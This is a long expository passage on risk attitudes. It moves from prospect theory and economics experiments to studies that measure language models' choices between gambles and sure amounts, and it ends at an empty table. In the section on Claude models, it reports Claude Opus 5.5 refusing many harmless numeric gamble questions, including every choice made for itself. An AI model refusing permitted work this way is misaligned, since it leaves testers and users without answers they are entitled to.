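For gains, the formula gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5%, a 50% chance 42% and a 99% chance 91%. People who weigh chances this way overvalue long shots and undervalue near-certainties. Tversky and Kahneman consider the formula a good approximation only for chances between 5% and 95%, so the weight for a 1% chance is an extrapolation. They warn that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether. But their students did overweight the smallest probability in the experiment, giving a 1% chance of $200 a median value of $10, five times its expected value.

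The weights and the value curve together produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. The table gives the students' median valuations.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median cash value | Risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Seeking |

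Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes. Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion. A student who was unusually cautious about likely gains, for example, was not reliably cautious about likely losses. The students' answers to the same question on different days were also not very consistent, with a correlation of only 0.55.

We can also use prospect theory to estimate how people would value the three options from the second section. With the median parameters, A (a 90% chance of 10) is worth 6.8, B (a 30% chance of 50) is worth 13.6, and C (a 1% chance of 5,000) is worth 186. Someone with these parameters chooses C, as an expected-value maximiser does, but would pay far more for it than its average of 50. Valuing C this way applies the formula well beyond the experiment, where no prize was larger than $400.

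The students were much more cautious about bets that could lose money. They would not accept an even chance of losing $100 until the possible gain reached about $202. Samuelson's colleague, who refused to risk $100 to win $200, was close to typical.

Compared with people like these, the same rule makes an expected-value maximiser look timid about lottery tickets and reckless about coin tosses. It won't pay more for a ticket than the average prize, but it will risk losing $100 on a coin toss if it could win any amount above $100.

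### Learning the odds by trying

Tversky and Kahneman's students could read the odds on a screen, but outside the laboratory people often have only their own experience to go on. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether this changes people's choices by giving 100 Israeli students the same gambles. Half the students read a description of the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one payoff drawn at random. They could press as often as they liked before choosing a button to play for real money.

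| Riskier option, and the alternative | Took the risk after reading the odds | Took the risk after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 32, or a sure 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32, or a 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 80% chance of 4, or a sure 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 students, but the pattern is clear. The students who sampled chose as though they gave the rare event too little weight. They passed up the rare chance to win 32 and took too little notice of the rare chance of losing 32. In the third choice, the rare event is winning nothing, so neglecting it makes the gamble more attractive. Experience therefore didn't make people more cautious or more reckless in general.

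Much of the difference comes from how little the students sampled. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in all. In the first choice, students typically drew seven times from the gamble, and 18 of the 25 never saw the 32. Even someone who draws 20 times has about a 39% chance of seeing a one-in-ten event fewer than the expected two times, and a 32% chance of seeing it more than twice. When a rare prize appeared less often than its true rate, 23% of students chose the option that offered it, compared with 58% otherwise.

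The psychologists Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that this sampling error explains the whole difference. In their account, people weigh what they have seen in the usual way but have not seen enough. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain. Under either explanation, a person who gave up on the 32 after seven blank draws resembles the greedy system from the previous section, which stops choosing an option after a few bad results.

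Two people can disagree about a risk for this reason even if they have the same attitude to it. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards, while a doctor with the same figures has also seen many children vaccinated without trouble. A similar disagreement could arise between a system trained on past records and a manager who reads a table of odds. In a fair comparison, the system and the person get the same kind of information, either a written description or a sample of outcomes.

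### Raising the stakes

Most experiments on risk use small or imaginary payoffs, so they may understate how cautious people would be with more at stake. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury designed the best-known test, which they described in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Subjects make ten choices between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both lotteries and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

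In the fourth row, at 40%, the safer lottery has the higher average, $1.76 against $1.60. In the fifth, at 50%, the riskier lottery has the higher average, $1.98 against $1.80. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one, while a risk-averse person switches later. Someone with constant relative risk aversion of 0.5 who counts only the money in the experiment makes six safe choices.

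Holt and Laury then multiplied the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times, the safer lottery pays $180 or $144, and the riskier one pays $346.50 or $9. They found that people were risk-averse even for payoffs below $5, and became much more so when the experimenters actually paid the larger amounts. Raising the amounts had no significant effect when they were only imaginary.

This fits poorly with the constant-relative-risk-aversion curve, under which people who consider only the money in the experiment should switch at the same point when every payoff is multiplied by 90.

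Other economists objected that nearly all the subjects had first gone through the menu at low stakes, which might have affected their later choices. In a follow-up, Holt and Laury (2005) gave each person only one set of payoffs. Higher real payments still made people significantly more cautious.

Holt and Laury's result is compatible with Tversky and Kahneman's view that paying subjects for their choices makes little difference, because the two claims are about different things. Tversky and Kahneman meant that the main patterns remain when subjects are paid. They cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. Holt and Laury measured how cautious people are, and their menu does not isolate long shots. So large real stakes can make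 people more cautious about ordinary gambles without removing their taste for long shots.

People who answer questions about imaginary money may therefore be a poor standard for a system that handles real money. If a system trades with a company's capital, its choices should be compared with those of people who would bear similar losses.

### How much of the caution is error

A choice can look cautious when the person just made a mistake. In Holt and Laury's menu, a careful risk-neutral person makes four safe choices, while someone who guesses in every row makes five on average and so looks slightly risk-averse. If the experimenters had arranged the rows so that a risk-neutral person would make seven safe choices, the guesser would look risk-seeking.

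Chavez, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, tried to separate children's preferences from their errors. In their data, 2,204 Chinese fifth graders each made 60 choices between sure amounts and gambles, with prizes of 2 to 200 tokens. The simplest analysis, which assumed constant relative risk aversion, gave the girls a coefficient of 0.946 and the boys 0.845, making the girls 12% more risk-averse, in line with decades of earlier research. An analysis that allowed for guessing, for errors that persist from one choice to the next, and for intelligence and personality put both coefficients at 0.970 and estimated that the children guessed in roughly one choice in seven.

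Accounting for guessing alone does not close the gender gap in risk-taking, despite the headline of Petrova (2026), *The gender gap in risk-taking disappears when economists account for guessing*. When Chavez and colleagues allowed only for guessing, the coefficients were 0.948 for girls and 0.843 for boys, almost the same as before. When they allowed only for persistent errors, the gap nearly closed, with coefficients of 0.949 and 0.939. A child who misjudges gambles in the same direction every time is hard to tell apart from one with a settled taste for risk, so whether a gap appears depends on how the economists model mistakes.

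The measured difference between boys and girls also depends on which curve researchers fit. Chavez and colleagues found that a more flexible curve, which lets relative risk aversion change with the stakes, fits the data better. With this curve, the boys are 29% more risk-averse than the girls at the smallest stakes. But when the published estimates are put into the paper's formula, the girls are more risk-averse above about 30 tokens, and at 200 tokens the coefficients are roughly 1.1 for boys and 1.5 for girls. Data from the same 2,204 children can therefore support the claim that girls are more cautious than boys, less cautious or no different.

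Small gambles raise another difficulty. Suppose a woman with $20,000 and constant relative risk aversion refuses a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100. Her coefficient of risk aversion must be at least about 18, which means she would also refuse a coin toss that could lose $1,000, even if heads paid $1 billion. Few people would refuse that second toss, so the curvature of her utility for wealth cannot explain why she refused the first.

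Khaw, Li and Woodford (2017), in *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias*, propose that people can be this cautious without having a curved utility function. In their model, people have only a noisy impression of the amounts on offer and make the best estimate they can from it. That estimate is closer to a typical amount than the impression is, as with the shrinkage described in the previous section.

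A simple version of the idea shows how this produces caution. Suppose someone registers amounts on a logarithmic scale and moves each impression a fifth of the way towards a typical value. A prize that is twice the sure amount then seems only 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as large. The prize has to be about 2.4 times the sure amount before an even chance of winning it seems equally good. This person values an even chance of winning 100 at 42, close to the certainty equivalent of 41 for someone with log utility and a wealth of 100. The same person would rather take an even chance of losing 100 than a sure loss of 50, because the larger loss also seems less than twice as large as the smaller one.

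A system that acts for people should treat the two explanations differently. It should respect their choice to sell the ticket for 42 if losing 50 would matter more to them than gaining an extra 50. But if they sell because they misjudge the numbers, a system that can use the numbers exactly has no reason to copy their mistake. People make the same choices in both cases, so training a system to imitate those choices would reproduce the error along with the preference.

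### What a successful long shot proves

People who admire human risk-taking usually have successes in mind, such as the founder who ignored the odds or the scientist who pursued an idea that colleagues had given up on. Suppose 1,000 people each take a 1-in-200 chance. About five of them will succeed, and there is less than a 1% chance that none will. People hear about the successes but rarely about the roughly 995 failures. Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a gamble only by the people who succeeded.

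We can't even tell from the successes whether the gamble was a good one. If each of the 1,000 people stakes 1 and each success pays 400, the group gets back about 2,000. If each success pays 100, the group gets back about 500. In both cases about five people win, and all of them are glad they ignored the advice.

Success is still some evidence of judgement. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people know something that raises their chance of success to 1 in 10, while the other 950 have a chance of 1 in 200. Each group will produce about five successes, so the people with this knowledge make up 5% of those who tried but about half of those who succeeded. An observer who assumes that all the winners had insight will misjudge about half of them, as will one who assumes they were all just lucky.

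Economists have some evidence on how business founders fared as a group, including those who failed. In *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment* (2002), Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that money invested in private American companies earned no more on average than money in public shares. The owners had usually concentrated their investment in one company, so they bore much more risk for the same return. A risk-neutral investor would not mind the extra risk, but a risk-averse one should have bought public shares. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen suggested that owners may enjoy running a business, prefer bets with a small chance of a large gain, or overestimate their company's chances of survival.

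Later data weakened the puzzle. Katya Kartashova, in *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited* (2014), applied the same method to a longer period and found that private companies earned considerably more than public shares between 1999 and 2007. The earlier result was largely specific to the 1990s, when public shares did unusually well. We therefore can't safely say that founders as a group make bad bets.

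A gamble with a high average payoff can still be a bad choice for most individuals. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010), Robert Hall and Susan Woodward studied founders backed by venture capital, who received an average of $5.8 million when they sold their companies or took them public. Hall and Woodward calculated that someone with constant relative risk aversion of 2 and savings of less than $700,000 would be better off in a salaried job. An expected-value maximiser with the same savings would found the company.

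*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, describes an experiment that gives clearer evidence of overconfidence. Players decided whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of firms. The top-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If five more players entered than the market had room for, the entrants broke even as a group. If more than five extra players entered, the group lost money.

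Players' rankings depended on chance in some rounds and on skill at a quiz in others. More players entered when skill counted. Entry was highest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their pay, apparently because they forgot that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. Many entrants expected to make money even though they expected the group as a whole to lose it. They thought the gamble was better than it was, so their entry did not show a taste for risk.

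### Four explanations of a success

Whether a cautious system would have missed a famous success depends on what kind of success it was. The table lists four possibilities, each for a stake of 1.

| Explanation | Chance of success and prize | Expected payoff | Would an expected-value maximiser take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good bet | 1 in 200, for 400 | 2 | Yes |
| Private information | 1 in 200 as outsiders see it, 1 in 20 as the taker does, for 100 | 0.5 to outsiders, 5 to the taker | Only if it has the information |
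| A bad bet that came off | 1 in 200, for 100 | 0.5 | No, unless it overestimates the odds |
| Poor for the taker, good for society | 1 in 200, for 100 to the taker and 300 to others | 0.5 to the taker, 2 in all | Only if its objective counts other people's gains |

An expected-value maximiser doesn't need human boldness to take the good bet. It may even stake too much on it, whereas a log-utility maximiser would stake about 0.25% of its wealth. Systems miss a bet like this when they pick whatever is most likely to succeed, when their utility levels off well below the prize, or when they have estimated the odds from too few trials.

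When someone takes a gamble because of private information, they and outsiders may have the same attitude to risk and disagree only about the facts. A system that refuses the gamble lacks that information. Making it more risk-seeking would be the wrong remedy, because it would then accept all the other 1-in-200 gambles too. A single success can't establish that the person knew something. A record of several such bets, with the reasons written down beforehand, would be much better evidence.

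People are especially likely to take the bad bet. Tversky and Kahneman's formula, again extrapolated to probabilities well below 5%, implies that the ticket is worth about 2.4 times its price to a typical person. A system is right to refuse it, even though the refusal will look foolish whenever someone else wins. The optimiser's curse can also lead a system to take the bad bet by mistake.

Bets that lose money on average for whoever takes them, but benefit others by more, are common in research and invention. Rival companies learn from a failed drug trial, and customers receive much of the benefit of a successful one. Overconfidence can lead a founder to take such a bet, to other people's benefit. An expected-value maximiser would refuse it if it counted only its owner's profit, but accept it if it counted the total benefit. A public funder could make the profit-maximising system accept by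 paying its owner for part of what others gain, without changing the system's attitude to risk.

### A thousand people and a thousand copies

People differ in what they know, how optimistic they are and how much risk they like to take, so a large population tries many things. But a thousand copies of one AI model, given the same facts, may all choose the same thing, even if each copy's choice is sensible by itself.

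Suppose there are 20 ways to attack a problem. One has an 8% chance of being right and each of the others a 5% chance, independently. A wrong approach fails however many people try it. Every copy of an expected-value maximiser picks the 8% approach, so together the copies have an 8% chance of solving the problem. If people spread themselves over all 20 approaches, they have a 65% chance as a group. Most of them have chosen an approach with lower odds than the copies did, and most will fail, but the group is about eight times as likely to succeed.

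The advantage of variety depends on the copies failing for a shared reason. If each attempt at an approach succeeded or failed independently, 20 copies each trying the 8% approach once would have an 81% chance of at least one success, compared with 65% for 20 people spread over the approaches. Variety is therefore most useful when nobody knows whether an idea is sound, and least useful when everyone knows that it can work and only the execution is uncertain.

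Variety in how people take risks can also waste effort. Camerer and Lovallo's players added no new ideas by crowding into one market, and people follow fashions. Copies of a model can also make different choices, because language models usually pick words partly at random and users give them different instructions. But if the copies share an error about which approach is best, random word choice may do little to correct it. Post-training can narrow the range of their choices further, as the previous section described.

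The copies choose alike because each one maximises the chance that its own attempt succeeds. If their owner had them maximise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, the best plan in the first example would be to assign each copy a different approach. This plan doesn't require overconfidence or a taste for risk, but someone has to coordinate the copies and accept that nearly all of them will fail.

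## Measuring the risk attitude of a language model

Researchers can give a language model the same kind of test that economists give people. They ask it to choose between a gamble and a sure amount, then vary the sure amount until its choice changes. The amount at which the model switches is its certainty equivalent for that gamble.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between a sure amount of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing, which has an expected value of 10. The sure amount was a whole number from 5 to 15. Language models pick words partly at random, so the researchers asked about each amount 50 times. They then fitted a curve to the share of times a model chose the sure amount and found the amount at which the curve crossed 50%.

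A test like this has limited precision. A model that compares averages chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens, but not over a sure 11. At 10 the options tie, and a model that always takes the sure amount there gets a fitted switch point of about 9.5, so Mikaelson and colleagues treat that score as risk-neutral. But a slightly cautious model with a true certainty equivalent of 9.1 would give the same answers.

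One switch point reveals little about how a model will behave elsewhere. A fuller test has these steps:

1. State a gamble's payoffs and odds, and offer sure amounts above and below its expected value, each in a fresh conversation.
2. Ask each question many times and find the amount at which the model takes the sure option half the time.
3. Swap the order of the options, reword the question and change the answer format. The switch point should stay where it was.
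4. Raise the stakes and change who receives the payoff. The switch point may reasonably move, and the tester needs to know how far.
5. Repeat the test with other odds, including long shots and possible losses.
6. Where the model has to judge the odds itself, ask how dangerous it thinks the situation is as well as what it will do. A model that misjudges a danger needs a different remedy from one that sees the danger and accepts it.

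### Newer models choose closer to the average

Mikaelson and colleagues gave the 20-token gamble to 15 OpenAI models from five generations. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, the same as someone with log utility who owns about 12 tokens. The certainty equivalent rose to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is risk-neutral on this grid. The smaller versions changed less steadily. The smallest model's certainty equivalent fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutral.

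The researchers suspect that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose by it. The older GPT models' answers fit this explanation, because they were closer to risk-neutral when the models reasoned before answering and when the models saw all eleven sure amounts together. Both conditions make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the alternatives.

Models' written explanations provide more evidence. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using gambles set in realistic stories. They had two other language models classify 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. The older models could usually do the arithmetic. Apart from GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 and Llama 3.3, every model stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and the stated value was rarely wrong.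 But the older models were more likely than the newer ones to set that value aside because of details in the story.

When models chose the option with the higher expected value, the newer model in all seven families was more likely to ignore the story altogether in its explanation. GPT changed most, from 35% of these answers with GPT-4o to 93% with GPT-5.6. So the newer models had become more willing to act on an average, as well as learning to calculate it, if the explanations reflect how the models really chose, which they may not.

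GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were exceptions to this trend. Both were more cautious than their predecessors when the question contained only numbers. GLM-5.2 valued a 50% chance of $400 at about $65.

### Changing the wording

If a model has a settled attitude to a gamble, it should give the same answer when the question is phrased differently. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They wrote 37 versions of the 20-token question with different phrasing or layout, including one in the style of a game-show host and one in legal language. They also added sentences to the question, such as a remark about what most people choose or a statement that it was Tuesday.

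These changes hardly affected GPT-5.6, Gemini or Grok. Opus 5's certainty equivalent moved by 0.95 tokens when the options changed places, and by 1.46 depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately. Different phrasings moved it by up to 0.86 tokens and added sentences by up to 0.91, even after the researchers left out the most extreme fifth of the results. Because these figures measure spread, Opus 5's larger values mean it was the least stable of the four models, although one sentence in the paper calls it the most stable.

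Some of Opus 5's changes of answer may have been reasonable, because one added sentence said that the tokens mattered a great deal and another said that they would convert to computing credits. Swapping the order of the options gives no such reason for a different answer.

A model can also give stable answers without maximising expected value. In some of the researchers' stories, a low outcome closed a bridge or led a regulator to seize a bank. Models chose the cautious option in these stories, and rewording the question barely changed their answers. Their answers were much less stable when a low outcome meant only less revenue or fewer trips. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a model is stable when the situation points to one clear rule, whether that rule is "take the higher average" or "never cross the threshold".

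### From 10 dollars to 10 million

To test the effect of stakes, Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble was equally likely to pay 50% more or 50% less than its expected value, so the largest paid either $5 million or $15 million. The table shows the approximate risk premiums as a percentage of the expected value.

| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
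|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |

A premium of 15% at the highest stakes means the model would accept a sure $8.5 million instead of the gamble. Someone with log utility and no other wealth would accept about $8.7 million. Sonnet 5 would accept $7.6 million, close to the $7.5 million that someone with constant relative risk aversion of 2 and no other wealth would accept.

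We would expect a person with moderate savings to become more cautious as the stakes rise, since $10 is trivial to them and $10 million is not. The 5% premium that Gemini and Opus 5 pay on a $10 gamble is harder to explain, because log utility would produce it only in someone whose entire wealth was about $15. People's reluctance to take small gambles is hard to explain for the same reason.

Mikaelson and colleagues do not know why the four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. The models may have learned the pattern from text about people, who also became more cautious at high real stakes in Holt and Laury's experiments. Post-training may instead have taught them to be careful when more depends on a decision. Either way, someone who tests a model with a small sum and then gives it a whole portfolio should expect it to take less risk with the portfolio.

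The prompt in this experiment stated the gamble's expected value, which may have encouraged the models to choose by it. Llama 4 appeared risk-neutral here, but in another experiment, with different prompts and some wider gambles, it valued a 50% chance of $400 at about $123. Its explanations there suggest that it saw no risk attitude specified in the prompts and chose a default itself. The default varied with the stakes.

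### Choosing for itself, for a person or for another AI

The 20-token gamble can also show whether a model takes the same risks for others as for itself. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for themselves, for a person and for another AI system. In the last two cases, the models had to estimate the other's preferences. The table gives certainty equivalents for the five models whose choices depended on the beneficiary, with GPT-5.6 for comparison. Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

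| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

All five were most cautious when choosing for a person. The instructions asked them to estimate that person's preferences, so the lower scores may reflect a belief that people are risk-averse, which is usually correct. GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B took about the same risks regardless of who would benefit. Cautious users of these four models may have to say how much risk they will accept.

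The researchers then told the models what the tokens were for. For a person, each token was worth $10. For an AI system, more tokens meant either more processors or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour. Eight of the nine models, all except GPT-5.6, changed at least one answer, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable changes were towards the sure amount. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for itself fell by 0.51 tokens when the tokens meant processors and by 1.06 when they meant steering. The researchers did not try to convince the models that the rewards were real, so these results show how models respond to a description of consequences.

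### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5 differed most from the other leading models when a gamble came with a realistic story. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 13 such stories, on subjects including medical treatment, crops, a subway extension and an AI system's own resources. Most models were close to risk-neutral in almost all of them. GPT-5.6 and Gemini were strongly cautious only in the story about investing a teachers' pension fund, while Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six.

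Opus 5's largest departure came in a story about its own independence. One set of rules would let it make a fixed number of decisions in every 100 without human review. The other would give it an even chance of making 80 or 10, for an average of 45. Opus 5 would accept a fixed number barely above 10 instead of the gamble. In one answer, it explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight would catch its errors. In their sample answers, GPT-5.6 and Gemini calculated the average of 45 and chose the gamble because that average was higher than the fixed number on offer.

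Calling Opus 5's choice extreme risk aversion would be misleading, because a risk premium measures caution only if the decision-maker wants more of whatever the gamble pays. If Opus 5 sees no benefit in more independence, or thinks that too much is dangerous, it could choose the lower number even if it were risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the models' attitudes to risk from how much the models valued each payoff.

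The pension story raises a different problem, because the risk-neutral answer depends on what the model averages. The risky fund is equally likely to return 12% or 2% a year for ten years. The average annual return is 7%, but a dollar grows to $3.11 in the good case and $1.22 in the bad one, for an average of $2.16. A safe fund would have to return 8% a year to match that. A model that prefers a safe 7.5% to the gamble counts as risk-neutral if we average the annual returns and risk-averse if we average the final wealth. Models used a more specialised calculation of this kind instead of the simple average in 82 answers, 74 of them about the pension fund.

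Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers excluded it from their analysis. It refused every time when choosing tokens for itself, 69% of the time when choosing for a person, and up to a third of the time on some gambles that contained only numbers. Opus 5 had refused none of its 17,750 questions.

Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5.5 as more extremely risk-averse, but their evidence suggests that many of its refusals were reactions to wording. The model refused the question about independent decisions 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the fixed number did. The refusals came from a safety filter, with no reasons given. Testers should report refusals separately from caution, because a refusal doesn't show which option the model would have chosen. Refusals still matter to anyone deploying the model, since a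 system that declines to decide can do as much harm as one that decides badly.

### What these tests leave out about long shots

All these gambles had even odds, so we can't tell from them how models treat long shots. The CARA and log investors in the first section roughly agreed about a coin toss but not about a long shot. A model could likewise choose by expected value at even odds but give almost no weight to a 1% chance.

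*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of odds on five older models and 120 people. Players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet part of their points on the colour of the one that hid a coin. The split between colours ranged from 6:4 to 9:1. The researchers fitted a formula to the choices to estimate how each player treated the probabilities. They concluded that all five models exaggerated high probabilities and understated low ones more than people did.

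Prospect theory describes the opposite error, in which people give small chances too much weight. If the models' pattern extended to much smaller chances, they would undervalue long shots that many people overvalue. But the least likely colour in this game had a 10% chance, so we can't infer from this result what the models would do with a chance of 1%.

The estimate may also reflect consistent choices rather than distorted probabilities. The models almost always bet on the more common colour, even at 6:4, while people sometimes chose the other one. Always choosing the more common colour is correct for a player who knows the odds. But when a formula infers beliefs from choices, this consistency could produce the same estimate as a belief that 60% is nearly certain.

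The size of the bets is easier to interpret. People staked about 25% at 6:4 and much more as the odds improved, while OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the odds. To maximise expected points on a favourable even-money bet, a player should stake as much as possible at both 6:4 and 9:1, so these two models' bets fit the calculating behaviour that Mikaelson and colleagues found in newer models. If winnings carried over from round to round, Kelly's rule would give stakes of 20% at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1, which is closer to what people did. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked less than 30%, and its total score was lower than people's.

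A direct test of long shots would offer chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, with prizes that keep the expected value the same. It would then repeat the offers at other expected values, because a model that refuses the 0.1% chance at first may be treating it as zero, or might accept it for a larger prize.

### Misjudging a danger or accepting it

Outside these tests, a model rarely has the exact odds. If it steers a drone towards an obstacle, it may have underestimated the danger, or estimated it correctly and accepted it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to distinguish these explanations in six models and 100 people. The participants flew a simulated drone through unpredictable wind, decided how urgently patients needed treatment, and divided money among investments of varying risk.

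In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed in one of five categories from cautious to aggressive. The researchers then fitted a curve for each participant, showing the expected category at each level of perceived danger. The curve's average height was the participant's risk attitude, and its steepness measured how strongly the participant's decisions responded to perceived danger.

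Separating a model's judgement of danger from its choice of action shows where its inconsistency comes from. In the drone task, the danger ratings from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max varied by about half their average under identical conditions, but it always chose the same category of action when its ratings were similar. Its inconsistency therefore came from judging the danger. In the medical task, Grok 4 chose its most common action only 66% of the time when its danger ratings were similar, so much of its inconsistency came from choosing the action.

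Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The agreement among the other five suggests that a model's ranking in one task can help predict its ranking in another, but someone deploying a new model can't know in advance whether it will be an exception.

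The method does not fully separate belief from attitude. In the drone task, participants rated the danger after their flight, so the result of a bold decision could have affected the rating. In the medical task, the penalty for treating a patient too late was larger than the penalty for treating one too early, so even a risk-neutral participant should give more patients priority. These features matter less for ranking models on one task than for calling any of them cautious in an absolute sense.

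Sun and colleagues also found that the models clustered near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. They attribute this to alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make models behave as people want, but didn't test that explanation. Six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people anyway.

Poker involves the same two steps but doesn't separate them. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, first against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 was the boldest and chose to enter about 45% of hands. Three models entered only about 18% to 23%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most cautious of them. When the compulsory bets were 20 times larger, most models entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less, and Gemini hardly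 changed.

A model may enter many hands because it is risk-seeking or because it overestimates its cards. When different models played one another, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini 8%. These win rates don't show that boldness was profitable, because a player who enters more hands tends to win more of them and can still lose money on the rest.

### The effect of alignment training

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested whether alignment training makes a model more cautious. They first asked 30 models to describe their risk attitude and say how much of $10 they would put into an investment that was equally likely to double or be lost. The models leaned towards caution but varied widely, and those that described themselves as risk-loving invested more.

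The investment question is a weak test of how cautious a model is, because the bet has an average gain of zero. A risk-averse investor should put in nothing, and a risk-neutral one has no reason to prefer one amount over another. The question can identify models that like risk, but it can't measure how much return a cautious model would give up for safety.

The main experiment used Mistral 7B, a small open model that had received little alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues trained separate copies of it on examples of harmless, helpful or honest behaviour, and another copy on all three. Most of the original model's answers were risk-neutral, but 98% of the answers from the copy trained on all three were risk-averse. This copy also invested less and had a stronger preference for government bonds over shares. Telling it to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change.

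The added caution also affected a practical task, in which the models read companies' earnings calls and scored how much each company planned to invest. The original model's average score was 0.124. Training for harmlessness lowered it to 0.050, and training for all three qualities lowered it to 0.001. Training for a single quality made the scores better at predicting later investment, but training for all three left no statistically significant relationship between the scores and later investment.

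This comparison is better evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models from different companies, because the copies differed only in their training. But it covers only one small, old model and one set of training examples. Developers also train current models to be helpful and avoid harm, yet GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are close to risk-neutral on most of the gambles described above. So alignment training can make a model much more cautious, but it doesn't have to. It may have made Claude Opus 5 more cautious, but confirming that would require testing the model before and after post-training.

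### Predicting other people's caution

A model that acts for someone needs an accurate estimate of that person's attitude to risk, as well as an attitude of its own. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of real survey respondents and asked the models to choose lotteries as those people would. The table compares the average coefficients of relative risk aversion, where higher numbers mean more caution.

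| City | Real respondents | GPT-4o's predictions | o1-mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

GPT-4o overestimated people's caution in every city. One Sydney lottery paid either 20 or 0.5 with equal probability. It is worth about 7.3 under the real respondents' average coefficient, but only 1.7 under GPT-4o's prediction. An adviser that relied on this prediction would turn down many gambles its clients wanted.

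Song and colleagues conclude that both models are more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini predicted less risk aversion in Hong Kong than the real answers showed. Prompts in Chinese made the predictions less accurate in both Chinese-speaking cities. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's coefficient was 0.357 with English prompts and 0.951 with Chinese ones, compared with a real figure of 0.130.

### Why the studies disagree

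Different studies describe language models as cautious, neutral or bold, and their descriptions sometimes differ even for models from the same company. The table collects results for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
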